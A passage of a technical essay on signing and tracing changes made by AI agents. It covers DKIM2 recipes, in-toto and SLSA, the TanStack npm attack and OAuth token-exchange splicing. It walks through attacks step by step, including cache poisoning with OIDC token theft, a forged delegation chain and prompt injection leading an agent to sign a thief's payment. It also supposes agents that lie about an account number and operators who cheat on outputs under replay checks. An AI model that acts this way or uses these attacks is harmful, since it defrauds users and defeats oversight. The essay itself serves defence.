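Vittorio Moccia (2026), in *A Deployment Profile for DKIM2 via Milter Interface*, reports two exchanges about null recipes from the working group's list. Philip Guenther of Proofpoint, a security gateway company, called reversibility "the opposite of a goal" for its customers and would not implement DKIM2 without null recipes. Allen Robinson of Google opposed them because they "reintroduce the concept of trust to DKIM2". Each is right about part of the problem, because a gateway can't hide a card number and also let strangers check what it removed.

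### Lying in a recipe

Moccia also objected on the list in April that "bad guys lie about recipes too" and that colluding intermediaries could produce consistent false recipes. Gondwana (2026) replied that an intermediary can't lie about its own changes without breaking the digest function, because its recipe has to reproduce the content that the previous hop signed.

Alice's message shows why. Suppose the list is dishonest and wants to blame her for false bank details:

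| What the list does | What mail.example finds |
|---|---|
| Adds the bank details as line 4 and copies lines 1 to 4 in its recipe, as if Alice had written them | The rebuilt body doesn't match B1 |
| Supplies invented text as Alice's original | The rebuilt body doesn't match B1 |
| Replaces B1 with a digest of the invented text | Alice's signature fails, because it covers V₁ |
| Discards Alice's fields and signs as the originator | The From line names shop.example, but the first signer is lists.example |

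Signers who collude can falsify more than a signer acting alone. Suppose the honest list sends its copy to relay-a.example, which passes it to relay-b.example, and a thief runs both. Relay A inserts the bank details, but the thief can write the records so that relay B appears to have done it, or invent an intermediate version of the message. Gondwana concedes that people can lie about what happened between domains they control. The two recipes together must still rebuild the list's copy, so the thief can't shift the blame to the list or to Alice.

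That protection is of little use if the domain it identifies is disposable. A thief can register relay-b.example for one attack and then abandon it, leaving mail.example with the correct name of a domain that nobody will use again. If the thief also controls the first signer's key, mail.example has no trustworthy digest to check the history against, and the whole history can be false.

Moccia describes another attack that could be used while DKIM and DKIM2 coexist. An attacker takes an old message that Alice signed with DKIM, writes a new one and supplies a recipe that turns the new message into the old one. A receiver that checks only the old signature would attribute the new message to Alice. Under version 09 this should fail if the new message still shows Alice's address, because the first DKIM2 signer would be the attacker's domain, not hers.

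### A truthful recipe for a harmful change

Gondwana's forgery against ARC, in which a thief replaces the text of a genuine list message, also works against DKIM2, and the thief doesn't need to lie. If the thief's recipe supplies the list's whole body as data and the thief signs from the address where the message arrived, every check succeeds and the result is PASS, with Alice's address still in the From line.

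Clayton and colleagues warn that a PASS doesn't mean the declared changes are benign. Emanuel Schorsch (2026), writing on the same list, argued that this makes it too dangerous to show users the original sender's name on a changed message. An attacker could alter the links in a genuine email from the US tax agency, or add a line asking people to call a number to make a payment. Schorsch leaned toward treating any change to the body as a DKIM failure, perhaps with exceptions for approved lists or small additions to the subject. He would still give spam filters the details of each change.

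The receiver can judge the change itself, which Moccia overlooks in drawing the stronger conclusion that trust in an intermediary is all or nothing. Moccia argues that mail.example doesn't need the recipe if it trusts the list, and that the recipe won't make the change safe if it doesn't. Without having any opinion of the list, mail.example can still scan the two added lines, or discard them and show Bob the message Alice signed. It can't safely judge the change by its size, though, because Schorsch's phone number would fit in a footer.

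### Size and cost

The recipe for Alice's message takes 63 bytes without its optional spaces, or 84 characters in base64. Removing an attachment makes the recipe much larger, because it has to contain everything the intermediary took out. Moccia compares the recipe's size with the default limits of two common mail servers. Postfix allows 102,400 bytes for one header field, and Sendmail allows 32,768 bytes for all header fields together. Email encodes an attachment in base64 and DKIM2 encodes the recipe again, so removing a file of roughly 50 kilobytes would nearly fill the Postfix limit. If a server cuts off an oversized field, no one after it can use the recipe.

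Some servers re-wrap an encoded attachment at a different line width, which leaves the file identical but changes nearly every line of the body. Moccia expects null recipes in this case too.

Writing a recipe also requires both versions of the message, from before and after the change. Many operators add email authentication through milters, plug-in filters that process a message as it enters or leaves a server. The incoming filter would have to store a copy where the outgoing one can retrieve it, which the older protocols didn't require. Moccia calculates that one extra millisecond per message would occupy 50 more processor cores on a system handling 50,000 messages a second, but this is an illustration, and nobody had measured the overhead across typical kinds of email by July.

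Attackers can make verification take a lot of computation, because version 09 doesn't limit the number of fields or the complexity of recipes. A receiver may refuse a recipe that is too complex, and Herr recommends that each operator limit the number of fields.

According to Moccia, tests of four implementations in July produced 14 failures on chains where the intermediaries had changed nothing. Three passages in the draft gave conflicting rules about whether such an intermediary needed to add a Message-Instance. Version 09 requires a new Message-Instance only when the digests have changed.

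Moccia proposes making body recipes optional instead. Each intermediary would still sign a digest of the body, so receivers could see who changed it but not how. This would require fewer resources, but mail.example would again have to judge unfamiliar mailing lists by reputation. The proposal is an individual draft that the working group has not adopted.

### Recipes for agents

The DKIM2 drafts deal only with email, so applying them to AI agents is inference. The design suits tools that make small, mechanical changes. Suppose Alice signs this instruction:

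```text
pay invoice 2217
limit 500 EUR
expires 2026-12-12
```

A bookkeeping tool changes the second line to "limit: EUR 500.00" and appends a ledger code. Its recipe could be:

```json
{"b": [{"c": [1, 1]}, {"d": ["limit 500 EUR"]}, {"c": [3, 3]}]}
```

The bank could then rebuild Alice's exact words, check her signature and read the limit she set, without needing to know or trust the tool. If the tool had raised the limit to 5,000, an accurate recipe would reveal the change, and an inaccurate one would produce text that didn't match her digest.

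Naming each hop's recipient would also help. If the orchestrator's signed order names the payment agent, another agent that finds a copy in a log can't present the order as its own, which it could do with a bearer token. The bank would still need a nonce to detect an order sent to it twice.

The reader agent's summary is harder to undo, because many different three-page invoices could have the same two-line summary. The recipe would have nothing to copy, so it would have to carry the entire invoice as data, and the bank would receive prices and other details that it may have no right to see. The bank could use the invoice text to catch a reader agent that miscopied the account number or lied about it, but not to catch a false number planted in the PDF itself.

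Alternatively, the reader could declare the change irreversible. A signed digest of the invoice would still help an investigator who has the PDF, but the bank would again have to trust the reader when deciding whether to pay.

Agents also combine inputs, which email forwarders rarely do. The payment order takes its limit from Alice's instruction and its account number from the reader's summary, but a DKIM2 recipe rebuilds only one previous version of one message. A recipe leading back to Alice's instruction would show the account number as text the orchestrator added, with no link to the reader or the invoice.

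## in-toto and SLSA: signed records of how software was built

A software release usually combines inputs from several places, much as Alice's payment order combines her limit with the reader's account number. Programs compile and package source code, translations and other people's libraries into output that looks nothing like the input, so a DKIM2-style recipe for undoing a compilation would have to contain the entire source.

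in-toto doesn't try to undo anything. Each party signs digests of what went into its step and what came out, and the user's computer compares these records with a plan that the project's owner signed in advance. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades the systems that produce such records by how hard it is to tamper with them.

### The layout and the links

*in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) has the project owner sign a plan called a **layout**, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each step and rules for the files going in and out. The person or machine that carries out a step (the "functionary") signs a record called a **link**. It lists the digests of the step's inputs ("materials") and outputs ("products"), the command that ran and details such as its return value.

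Suppose Diana maintains pay, a program that payment agents use to send orders to banks. Her layout has three steps:

| Step | Who may sign | Materials | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| tag | The developer | None | pay.c (source code), pay.po (translations) |
| build | The build server | pay.c from tag | pay (the compiled program) |
| package | The packager | pay from build, pay.po from tag | pay.pkg |

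In the layout, the build step looks like this:

```json
{
  "_name": "build",
  "threshold": 1,
  "pubkeys": ["build-server"],
  "expected_materials": [
    ["MATCH", "pay.c", "WITH", "PRODUCTS", "FROM", "tag"],
    ["DISALLOW", "*"]
  ],
  "expected_products": [["CREATE", "pay"], ["DISALLOW", "*"]],
  "expected_command": "gcc pay.c -o pay"
}
```

The MATCH rule requires the build server to use a pay.c with the same digest as the one the tag step produced. CREATE requires pay to be a new file, and DISALLOW rejects any file that no earlier rule accepted. The threshold is the number of functionaries who must sign links that record the same result.

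Before installing pay.pkg, the user's computer makes these checks:

1. It verifies Diana's signature on the layout and checks that the layout hasn't expired.
2. For each step, it discards links without a valid signature from a listed key, then compares the number left with the threshold.
3. It applies the rules for materials and products.
4. It runs any inspections in the layout, such as unpacking pay.pkg to compare the files inside with earlier products, and applies the rules again.

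### Swapping a file between steps

A thief breaks into the server that stores files between steps and replaces pay.c with a version that diverts payments. The build server compiles it without noticing. The links contain these digests, shortened here:

```text
tag       products:   pay.c bff95e    pay.po 41d07c
build     materials:  pay.c e3a812
          products:   pay 25c696
package   materials:  pay 25c696      pay.po 41d07c
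          products:   pay.pkg 90be14
```

All three signatures verify, and the package step used exactly the program that the build step produced. Only the MATCH rule for pay.c fails, because bff95e and e3a812 differ. The user's computer blocks the installation, and Diana knows that someone changed the file after the tag step and before the compiler read it.

Other attacks on the same build fail different checks:

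| What the thief does | What fails |
|---|---|
| Replaces the compiled program before packaging | The MATCH rule for pay in the package step |
| Skips the tag step and supplies new source code | The count of links, because tag has none |
| Signs a build link with a new key | The signature check, because the layout doesn't list that key |
| Slips an extra file into the build | The DISALLOW rule |
| Steals the build server's key | Nothing, if the threshold is 1 |

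A missing step is easy to detect because the layout specifies which steps there should be, whereas nobody lists an email's forwarders beforehand.

The thief can use the build server's key to sign a link that pairs the genuine digest of pay.c with a malicious program. A threshold of 2 would expose this, because an honest second builder would get a different digest for pay. Debian, a Linux distribution, uses in-toto this way. Independent organizations rebuild its packages, and a user can require k of the n organizations to agree. This depends on reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces the same bytes.

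If the thief steals Diana's own key, they can sign a new layout and replace the entire process. Torres-Arias and colleagues recommend keeping that key offline, which is practical because she rarely needs it.

### How in-toto would have fared against past attacks

Torres-Arias and colleagues collected 30 attacks on software suppliers from January 2010 to January 2019 and worked out whether three real in-toto deployments would have detected them. In 23 cases the attacker hadn't compromised a signing key, and all three deployments would have caught the attack. The other seven separated them:

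| Deployment | Attacks detected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Control Plane's automated cloud builds, without thresholds | 25 of 30 | 83% |
| Debian's independent rebuilders | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Datadog's plug-ins for its monitoring software | 30 of 30 | 100% |

The figures are the designers' own judgment of what would have happened if the victims had used in-toto with a well-written layout, and nobody reran the attacks to check. For some attacks, the designers had to guess what access the attacker had. Comparing the rows is more informative than the percentages, because it shows that the protection in-toto gives depends on how the owner assigns keys and thresholds.

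Verification added less than 0.6 seconds to installing a Datadog plug-in on a laptop, and in-toto's records took up about 19% of Datadog's package repository.

### One format for many kinds of statement

A layout suits a project whose owner controls every step. A company that installs thousands of other people's packages needs records in a common format, which in-toto's later Attestation Framework provides. An attestation about Diana's package might look like this, with the real format's web addresses replaced by names and most of the predicate left out:

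```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    {"name": "pay.pkg", "digest": {"sha256": "90be14..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA build provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "builder": "build.example",
    "source": "diana/pay, release 2.1",
    "workflow": "release"
  }
}
```

The subject of an in-toto statement identifies the file by its digest, so the statement can't be about any other file. The predicate holds the claims, and the predicate type, such as one for builds or one for vulnerability scans, defines how to read them. The signer puts the whole statement in a DSSE envelope, which carries its exact bytes alongside the signature, so the verifier doesn't have to reconstruct them from separate fields.

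Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, note that a valid signature does not make the signed statement true or complete. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, a 2026 paper on deciding when an agent's work may take effect, also warns against treating in-toto or SLSA statements as proof that a human authorized something.

### SLSA's build levels

The current version of SLSA is 1.2, according to SLSA's *Tracks*. Its levels for builds, which SLSA's *Build* sets out, depend mainly on who writes the provenance and whether an attacker could interfere with it:

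| Level | Requirement | Attacker it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists, though it may be incomplete and unsigned | None, since forging it is trivial, but it helps catch mistakes such as building from the wrong source |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Someone who alters the package after the build |
| 3 | The platform also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own steps | Most attackers who tamper during the build, including insiders and the platform's other customers |

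At level 2, attacking the build itself may still be easy, but it has to be deliberate, which deters employees who could lose their jobs. At level 3, an attacker has to exploit a weakness in the platform, which most adversaries can't do.

These levels don't cover whether the source code is trustworthy. Version 1.2 restored a separate set of levels for source code, with evidence such as who reviewed a change.

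### Malicious packages with valid provenance

On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of open-source JavaScript libraries. The packages appeared on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, with valid provenance naming TanStack's own repository and release process. TanStack's *Postmortem* gives the sequence:

1. The attacker copied a TanStack repository on GitHub and proposed a change to the original. An automated check ran the proposed code with access to the repository's shared cache of downloaded packages.
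2. That code planted malicious files in the cache, under the name that the release process would later look up. The attacker then emptied the proposal and closed it.
3. Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, which started the release process. It loaded the planted files and ran them.
4. The malicious code searched the release machine's memory for an OIDC token, a short-lived credential with which GitHub vouches for a running process to other services. It used the token to publish directly to npm.

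The malware collected passwords and keys from computers that installed the packages. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware inside. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath, according to the SLSA project's response to the attack (SLSA, 2026).

The attacker had also used the stolen token to obtain signatures from Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived signing certificates and lists signatures in a public log. The provenance correctly named the build platform, the repository and the release process. It was good evidence of where the packages came from, and would have exposed an impostor publishing from another repository. But it didn't show that TanStack's maintainers had written the code or that the release process had reached its publishing step. The tests had failed, and the process had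 skipped that step.

Several reports said the packages had level 3 provenance. The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance meets only level 2, and that a level 3 platform would have blocked this attack by isolating the cache and the signing credentials. The project has an interest in defending its levels, but its argument is sound, because the attack relied on a cache and credentials that were not isolated, which level 3 forbids. However, GitHub's current route to level 3 has a weakness. It requires developers to call a shared build process instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls it.

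A stricter check of the provenance wouldn't have helped users, because the builder, repository and process were all the expected ones. Checking whether the run had succeeded would have helped, since both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. It might also have helped to rebuild the packages independently, or to compare their files with the source that a developer signed, as Datadog does, because the malicious packages contained a 2.3-megabyte file that wasn't in TanStack's source.

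The attacker listed the author of the malicious commit (a saved change to the code) as "claude", with an invented address. Anthropic's model wasn't involved. Anyone can type any name into a commit's author field, so an agent's name there is no evidence that the agent wrote the code.

### The maintainers' reply

TanStack published its postmortem the same day. Its maintainers had learned of the attack from outside researchers about half an hour after the first malicious packages appeared. They had no alerts on their own releases. They considered themselves lucky that the malware broke the tests, since a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. They emptied the caches, restructured the vulnerable check and locked the outside components in their automated processes to specific versions.

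They also criticized the publishing arrangement. Once a project authorizes a process to publish, any code running inside that process can obtain a token, and nobody reviews individual releases. TanStack proposed either returning to short-lived npm tokens with manual review or checking which step a release came from.

heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack admitted in a later post that it had been careless, since GitHub had warned for years about the trigger that ran the attacker's code. The maintainers removed the trigger and turned off the caches. GitHub says its tool for updating dependencies now waits until a release is at least three days old before proposing it, except for security fixes. That delay would have protected the tool's users from this attack without any check of provenance.

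### A plan for Alice's invoice

In principle, a layout could cover Alice's payment too:

```text
read     invoice.pdf                   ->  summary.txt
order    summary.txt, instruction.txt  ->  order.json
pay      order.json                    ->  confirmation.json
```

MATCH rules would connect the three steps. If someone replaced the summary on its way to the orchestrator, the digests would differ and the check would fail. The orchestrator's link lists both the summary and Alice's instruction as materials, so an investigator could trace the account number back to the reader and the PDF, which would not be possible with a DKIM2 recipe. Because the layout specifies that the reader produces a new file, the check would not flag an honest summary as tampering, but it would also pass a false one.

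A threshold could catch some false summaries. Two readers would rarely write identical text, but Alice could require them to agree on the amount and account number. That would expose one reader's mistake or lie, but not a false number planted in the PDF, because both readers would copy it.

The larger difficulty is that a build repeats the same steps for every release, while an agent chooses its steps as it works. If the invoice turns out to be in dollars, the orchestrator may call a currency converter that isn't in the layout, and a strict layout would reject the legitimate payment. Adding a rule that allows any extra file would let the payment through, along with anything a thief inserted. The orchestrator could write a new plan for each task, but it would have to sign the plan before any agent opened the invoice PDF, so that instructions hidden in it couldn't influence the plan.

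*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes setting the conditions for an action in advance and letting the agent choose the steps. In its example, an agent that wants to release software must collect signed statements from the testing system, the code review system and a security scanner. Each statement carries the request's identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse an old approval. For Alice's payment, the bank could require her signed limit and a statement from the supplier confirming its account number, however many tools the orchestrator called. This would stop the thief's altered PDF, provided the supplier's statement didn't also come from the PDF.

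The open-source project OpenFab applies a similar idea to code that AI helps write. It turns a request into a specification with automated tests, produces the code, runs the tests and signs provenance only if they pass (TODO Group, 2026). A set number of people must also approve the result. The quality of the check depends on how well the specification reflects the request, since the tests can't detect a requirement that OpenFab left out of the specification.

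### Binding a credential to a list of tools

An agent's owner can fix which tools it may use, even if its steps are unpredictable. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) considers an agent that has a certificate for writing and testing code and later gains a web browser from a plug-in store. An ordinary certificate remains valid because the agent's key hasn't changed.

Zhou's certificate includes a digest of the agent's tools. For each tool i, the list contains an identifier idᵢ, a version vᵢ, a digest of the tool hᵢ and its permissions Pᵢ:

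H = SHA-256(canonical({(id₁, v₁, h₁, P₁), …, (idₙ, vₙ, hₙ, Pₙ)}))

When the agent requests access, the verifier computes the same digest from the agent's current tools and refuses the request if the result differs from H. Adding the browser changes the digest, so the agent needs a new certificate, which a person or organization must authorize. The digest excludes conversations and stored memories because they change constantly.

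The verifier also checks the chain of certificates from a trusted root down to the agent. An agent cannot pass on more authority than it has, and each certificate allows fewer further levels of delegation than the one above it.

If a tool's source code isn't public, Zhou hashes only its public description, which consists of its name, version and interface. The digest therefore wouldn't change if the bank's transfer tool began sending money elsewhere but kept the same description. The check also depends on an accurate list of current tools, and a compromised host could submit the old list. H also stays the same if the payment agent sends money to a thief's account using only its approved transfer tool.

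A related proposal, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), also compares the agent's model and the digest of its system prompt (its standing instructions) with approved values before the agent runs. So far this exists only as a simulation. The checks run once, when a request first arrives. They run inside the same program as everything else and use no signatures.

*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, points out that such provenance still can't establish that an agent's behavior matches what its principal wants.

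### Checking behavior by running the model again

Zhou's method for checking what an agent did with its tools resembles Debian's rebuilders. A verifier gives the declared model the recorded inputs and compares the new output with the recorded one. A large difference suggests that the operator used another model or altered the output.

Compilers can be made to produce identical bytes every time, but language models often can't, so the verifier has to tolerate some variation. In 15,120 comparisons across nine models from seven providers, Zhou found that the models differed by a factor of 5.8 in how consistently they reproduced their own output. A cheating operator can hide a change more easily when the model is less consistent.

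Checking every output would double the work, so a verifier might check a random sample. If an operator cheats on a fraction ε of outputs and every check of a bad output detects it, the chance of passing n random checks is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a small probability α gives Zhou's bound on how much cheating could remain:

ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With α at 0.05, passing 100 checks limits the cheating to about 3% of outputs, and passing 1,000 limits it to about 0.3%. These limits are useful to a company auditing its payment agent over a year, but they are little help in checking Alice's single payment, which a bank would have to replay individually.

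Zhou also proves that one agent whose behavior nobody can check breaks verification for every agent after it. If nobody can replay the orchestrator, replaying the payment agent shows only that it followed the order it received. Zhou therefore recommends putting the most consistent models in the middle of a chain.

In tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents making real model calls, the system detected all seven attack scenarios as they happened, with no false alarms and less than 0.02% overhead. Checking a certificate took 97 microseconds in the basic version and 13.8 milliseconds in a version that hides details such as the full tool list from the verifier.

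These results mostly concern changed tools, forged certificates and altered records. For three attacks on the agents' behavior, including injected content that corrupts an agent's answers, Zhou used the records afterwards to trace what had happened. Replay wouldn't reveal the thief's PDF, because the same model, given the same invoice with the false notice, would probably return the same false account number, and the verifier would count that as a successful reproduction.

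### Attestations for agent runs

Some developers have dropped the advance plan and use in-toto's statement format to record what an agent did. One proposed predicate, the decision receipt, covers a single tool call. For Alice's payment it might contain:

```json
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "bank_transfer", "digest": {"sha256": "5d20aa..."}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "decision receipt v0.1",
  "predicate": {
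    "decision": "allow",
    "reason": "480 is within the limit of 500",
    "policyId": "alice-payments",
    "policyDigest": {"sha256": "c81f36..."},
    "issuedAt": "2026-12-11T09:30:00Z",
    "sequence": 3,
    "previousReceiptDigest": {"sha256": "07be92..."},
    "issuerId": "supervisor.example"
  }
}
```

The subject's digest covers the call's input, which here is the amount and account number. The receipt shows which rules a program applied to the call and the resulting decision. It doesn't show whether Alice agreed to those rules. That is left to a separate attestation, which the proposal, *Predicate type*, describes as forthcoming. GitHub lists the request to add the predicate to in-toto's collection as closed.

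The proposal is inconsistent about who signs. In one passage, the agent or device making the decision signs, and in another, a supervisor that enforces the rules does. Given the TanStack attack, the supervisor looks like the better choice, because an agent that holds its own signing key is vulnerable in the same way as a build that can reach its publishing token. Prompt injection could lead the agent to sign an "allow" for the thief's payment.

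Digests link each receipt to the one before, but someone could still remove the last few. The proposal therefore has the build platform record the number of receipts and the digest of the final one in its SLSA provenance, without vouching for the receipts' contents.

In a design by Kainan and Hershman of the software company JFrog, each session with a coding agent produces a log of prompts, tool calls and replies. When someone commits the code, a program signs an in-toto statement whose subject is the commit. The statement lists the digests of all the sessions that affected the commit, and it must also name an accountable person. This suits agents better than a layout does, because nobody has to know the steps, or even the commit's identifier, before the work begins.

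A gate then compares the statement with the company's rules and lets the commit into use only if it passes. The gate can easily check whether the model is on an approved list. Checking whether the code does what the written task asked for is harder, and Kainan and Hershman leave that to a separate engine that reads the logs and signs its own assessment. Their paper describes these components but doesn't report them in operation. Patchwork, a small open-source tool, already writes in-toto statements linking agent sessions to commits, but the feature was off by default in version 0.6.9 while its format settled.

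Signing such a statement doesn't prevent anyone from deleting it, so the gate rejects any commit whose statement is missing. The gate can't detect a session that the logging program never captured, because a statement listing two sessions looks complete even if there were three.

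## OAuth token exchange: naming the user and the agent in one token

in-toto attestations are useful when somebody has time to inspect a file before relying on it. A bank that receives a transfer order has only moments to decide, and normally checks the token that came with the order. That token probably follows OAuth, a set of standards for giving an application limited access to an account without giving it the password.

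OAuth is nearly two decades old. Its working group at the IETF spent part of this autumn examining whether its assumptions still hold when software agents act with less human involvement, as Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes. How to identify agents was also a recurring theme at the IETF's latest meeting, in San Francisco, according to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

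### Impersonation and delegation

The simplest way for the payment agent to reach Alice's account is to use her token. The bank's log would then show only Alice:

```text
09:30:04  user=alice  transfer 480 EUR
```

If Alice denies sending the order, this line doesn't show whether she or her agent sent it. A more useful log would name the agent as well:

```text
09:30:04  user=alice  actor=payment-agent  transfer 480 EUR
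```

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), a standard also known as RFC 8693, calls the first arrangement impersonation and the second delegation. An agent that impersonates Alice has her rights within some defined context, and the bank can't tell the agent from her. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the bank knows it is acting for Alice.

The authorization server can limit an impersonation token to one purpose, a few minutes or a single use. These limits reduce the damage a thief can do with a stolen token, but they don't help identify who used the token.

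### Exchanging one token for another

RFC 8693 lets a program trade the tokens it has for a new one. Suppose the bank's authorization server handles all the exchanges for Alice's payment. The orchestrator sends it a request like this, simplified here:

```text
grant_type     token-exchange
subject_token  (Alice's token)
actor_token    (the orchestrator's own token)
audience       transfers.bank.example
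scope          payments
```

The **subject token** represents the person the orchestrator is making the request for, and the **actor token** represents the party that will act. The audience is the service where the orchestrator wants to use the new token. The server must validate both tokens and then decides what to issue under its own policy. If the request has no actor token, the result can only be impersonation.

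The new token is often a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed set of statements called claims. Three of them matter most here:

- **sub** identifies the subject, Alice.
- **act** identifies the actor, meaning the party now acting for her.
- **may_act** identifies a party that is allowed to become the actor. If Alice's original token has a may_act claim naming the orchestrator, the server can use it to refuse a request from any other agent.

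After the first exchange, the token has Alice as sub and the orchestrator as act. For the second exchange, that token becomes the subject token and the payment agent's own token is the actor token. The server moves the orchestrator one level down and issues this:

```json
{
  "iss": "auth.bank.example",
  "aud": "transfers.bank.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "payments",
  "exp": 1796981700,
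  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

Here `iss` is the server that issued the token, `aud` is the audience, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. The outermost `act` claim identifies the current actor, and the most deeply nested one identifies the earliest.

The bank can now tell who is calling and for whom. It still has no proof of the 500-euro limit, because "payments" is only a category of access. The token also leaves out the reader agent and the account number it supplied.

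Only the authorization server signs this token. Neither agent signs anything that reaches the bank, whereas in ARC and DKIM2 each participating intermediary signs its own record. The server writes the record of who delegated to whom, so that record is only as reliable as the server's checks.

An exchange also leaves the old tokens valid and creates no lasting link between them and the new one. If Alice revokes the orchestrator's access a minute later, the payment agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the server's operator has built a way to pass the revocation along.

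### Prior actors are "informational only"

In section 4.1 of the standard, Jones and colleagues write that prior actors "identified by any nested act claims are informational only". The bank must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request.

If the bank stops trusting Alice's orchestrator after a break-in, a token that names the payment agent as the current actor and nests the orchestrator beneath it will still pass. The standard doesn't allow the transfer service to refuse a token because of a nested name. The bank would have to stop the orchestrator earlier, by having the authorization server reject its token exchanges.

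The rule makes sense when several servers issue tokens in turn, since the last one may have just copied the earlier names. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual draft from April, states that the current issuer hasn't independently authenticated a prior actor merely because the actor's name appears in a token it reissued.

An implementer named Binula asked the OAuth mailing list whether a server must always preserve the full history in the nested claims, and whether it should keep or merge repeated entries when the same agent appears twice. RFC 8693 doesn't specify either, so an investigator can't assume that a token with two actors came from a chain with only two.

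Two companies may each have an agent called "payment-agent", so McGuinness's draft would require every act claim to include the issuer or naming system that gives the name its meaning. The draft also separates the agent from the OAuth client, the application registered with the server, because one registered application may run many agents. Other drafts, including *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), would replace the nested claims with signed records of each step.

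### Splicing two delegations together

In February 2026, Chiradeep Chhaya sent the OAuth working group a report, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, that explains how a dishonest intermediary could get an honest server to sign a false history. The discussion continued into March.

Suppose Bob runs a company, and his planning agent delegates to a payroll agent that pays salaries. The bank allows the payroll agent to send transfers without asking anyone to confirm them. Bob and Alice have never met, but their agents run on the same cloud service. A thief who has taken over Alice's orchestrator proceeds as follows:

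1. The thief takes the token that names Alice as the subject and the orchestrator as the actor. It is genuine, and came from Alice's own delegation.
2. The thief finds the payroll agent's token in a shared log. It is also genuine, but came from work for Bob.
3. The thief sends both to the authorization server, with Alice's as the subject token and the payroll agent's as the actor token.
4. The server checks each signature and expiry time. Both tokens are valid, and RFC 8693 doesn't require the server to check that they belong together.
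5. The server signs a new token:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "payments",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payroll-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "orchestrator"
    }
  }
}
```

This token records a delegation from Alice's orchestrator to the payroll agent that never happened. The thief can use it to send money from Alice's account without triggering a confirmation, and the log will attribute the transfer to an agent that had no part in it.

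Chhaya expected the objection that prior actors are informational only, and answered that people use whatever a log contains. Auditors read the log to find out who authorized an action, and companies use it to check whether a human took part or how many agents the request passed through. The objection also doesn't apply in this example, because the false name is the payroll agent's, and the payroll agent is the current actor, which the bank is supposed to consider.

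Chhaya also describes a version in which the other agent cooperates and hands over its own token. This is a weaker case of false history because, if the payroll agent knowingly accepts Alice's authority from the orchestrator, the token accurately records a delegation that nobody should have allowed.

Chhaya's report derives the attack from the text of the standard, with help from Claude and Gemini, and does not demonstrate it on a real system. A server's existing checks might stop it, since RFC 8693 allows the server to authenticate whoever requests an exchange, and the server could then reject the payroll agent's token if it came from the orchestrator. Binding the new token to the payroll agent's key would also stop the thief. But both measures are optional, and Chhaya knew of no mainstream authorization server that checks whether a delegation chain is genuine.

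### Proposed remedies

Chhaya's first suggestion was to make servers enforce may_act. If Alice's token allowed only the payment agent to act next, the server would reject the payroll agent. Ayesha Dissanayaka, who is working on an OAuth draft for agents that act on a user's behalf, agreed that there was a gap but doubted that anyone could list the permitted agents in advance. An orchestrator often discovers which agents it needs only partway through a task, and listing every possible one would make tokens enormous.

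Dissanayaka's alternative is for the orchestrator to go back to the authorization server whenever it needs another agent. The server checks its policy, or sends Alice a notification asking for her approval if the risk is high. It then issues a token addressed to the chosen agent, and accepts a later exchange only if

aud(subject token) = sub(actor token)

If the server has addressed Alice's token to the payment agent, a thief can't combine it with the payroll agent's token, because the names differ. Chhaya thought this was the right basis for a fix but pointed out that the thief could ask the server for a token addressed to the payroll agent. Comparing the names is therefore useful only if the server has first checked that Alice's orchestrator may delegate to the payroll agent.

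The audience claim is optional in a JWT, and without one there is nothing to compare. A busy agent may run as dozens of copies with separate identifiers, so the server needs a list of which copies belong to which agent. Each delegation also adds a request to the authorization server, and agents can't delegate if that server is down.

Chhaya also proposed having the server sign a receipt for each delegation. Receipts wouldn't prevent a splice that the server approved by mistake, but an investigator could use them to check each step without relying on the last server's copy of the history.

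Jeff Lombardo of Amazon Web Services opposed new mandatory rules. He argued that whether to accept an exchange is a decision about risk and that no single rule suits every server, especially since nobody can predict which agents a task will need. He wanted agents to give the server more context about what they intend to do. He supported standardizing a chain of actors, but in a separate document and not for every exchange, because the chain helps auditors but also reveals past interactions.

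Chhaya largely accepted this and then asked only that published guidance name the attacks and recommend defaults where the right choice is clear. That request seems justified, because a small company building on RFC 8693 is unlikely to weigh a risk it has never heard of. The bank can choose its own policy for Alice's agents, but it should at least know that checking two tokens separately doesn't show that they belong together.

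### The Microsoft flaw is a poor precedent

Chhaya cited CVE-2025-55241, a critical flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID login service, as evidence that such attacks happen in practice. Lombardo identified two causes. Microsoft's system wrapped actor tokens inside an unsigned JWT, and the Azure AD Graph API, which received them, didn't check that the token came from the organization whose data the caller wanted. An attacker could therefore edit the unsigned part to name a user in another organization.

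Checking signatures would have stopped the Microsoft attack, according to Lombardo. It would not stop a splice, which needs no editing because every token in it has a valid signature. The missing organization check is somewhat closer to splicing, since the service accepted a token outside the context it came from. Chhaya conceded that the connection was weaker than the report had suggested. The flaw shows how much damage a badly checked actor token can do, but it isn't an example of splicing.

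### Transaction tokens: context within one organization

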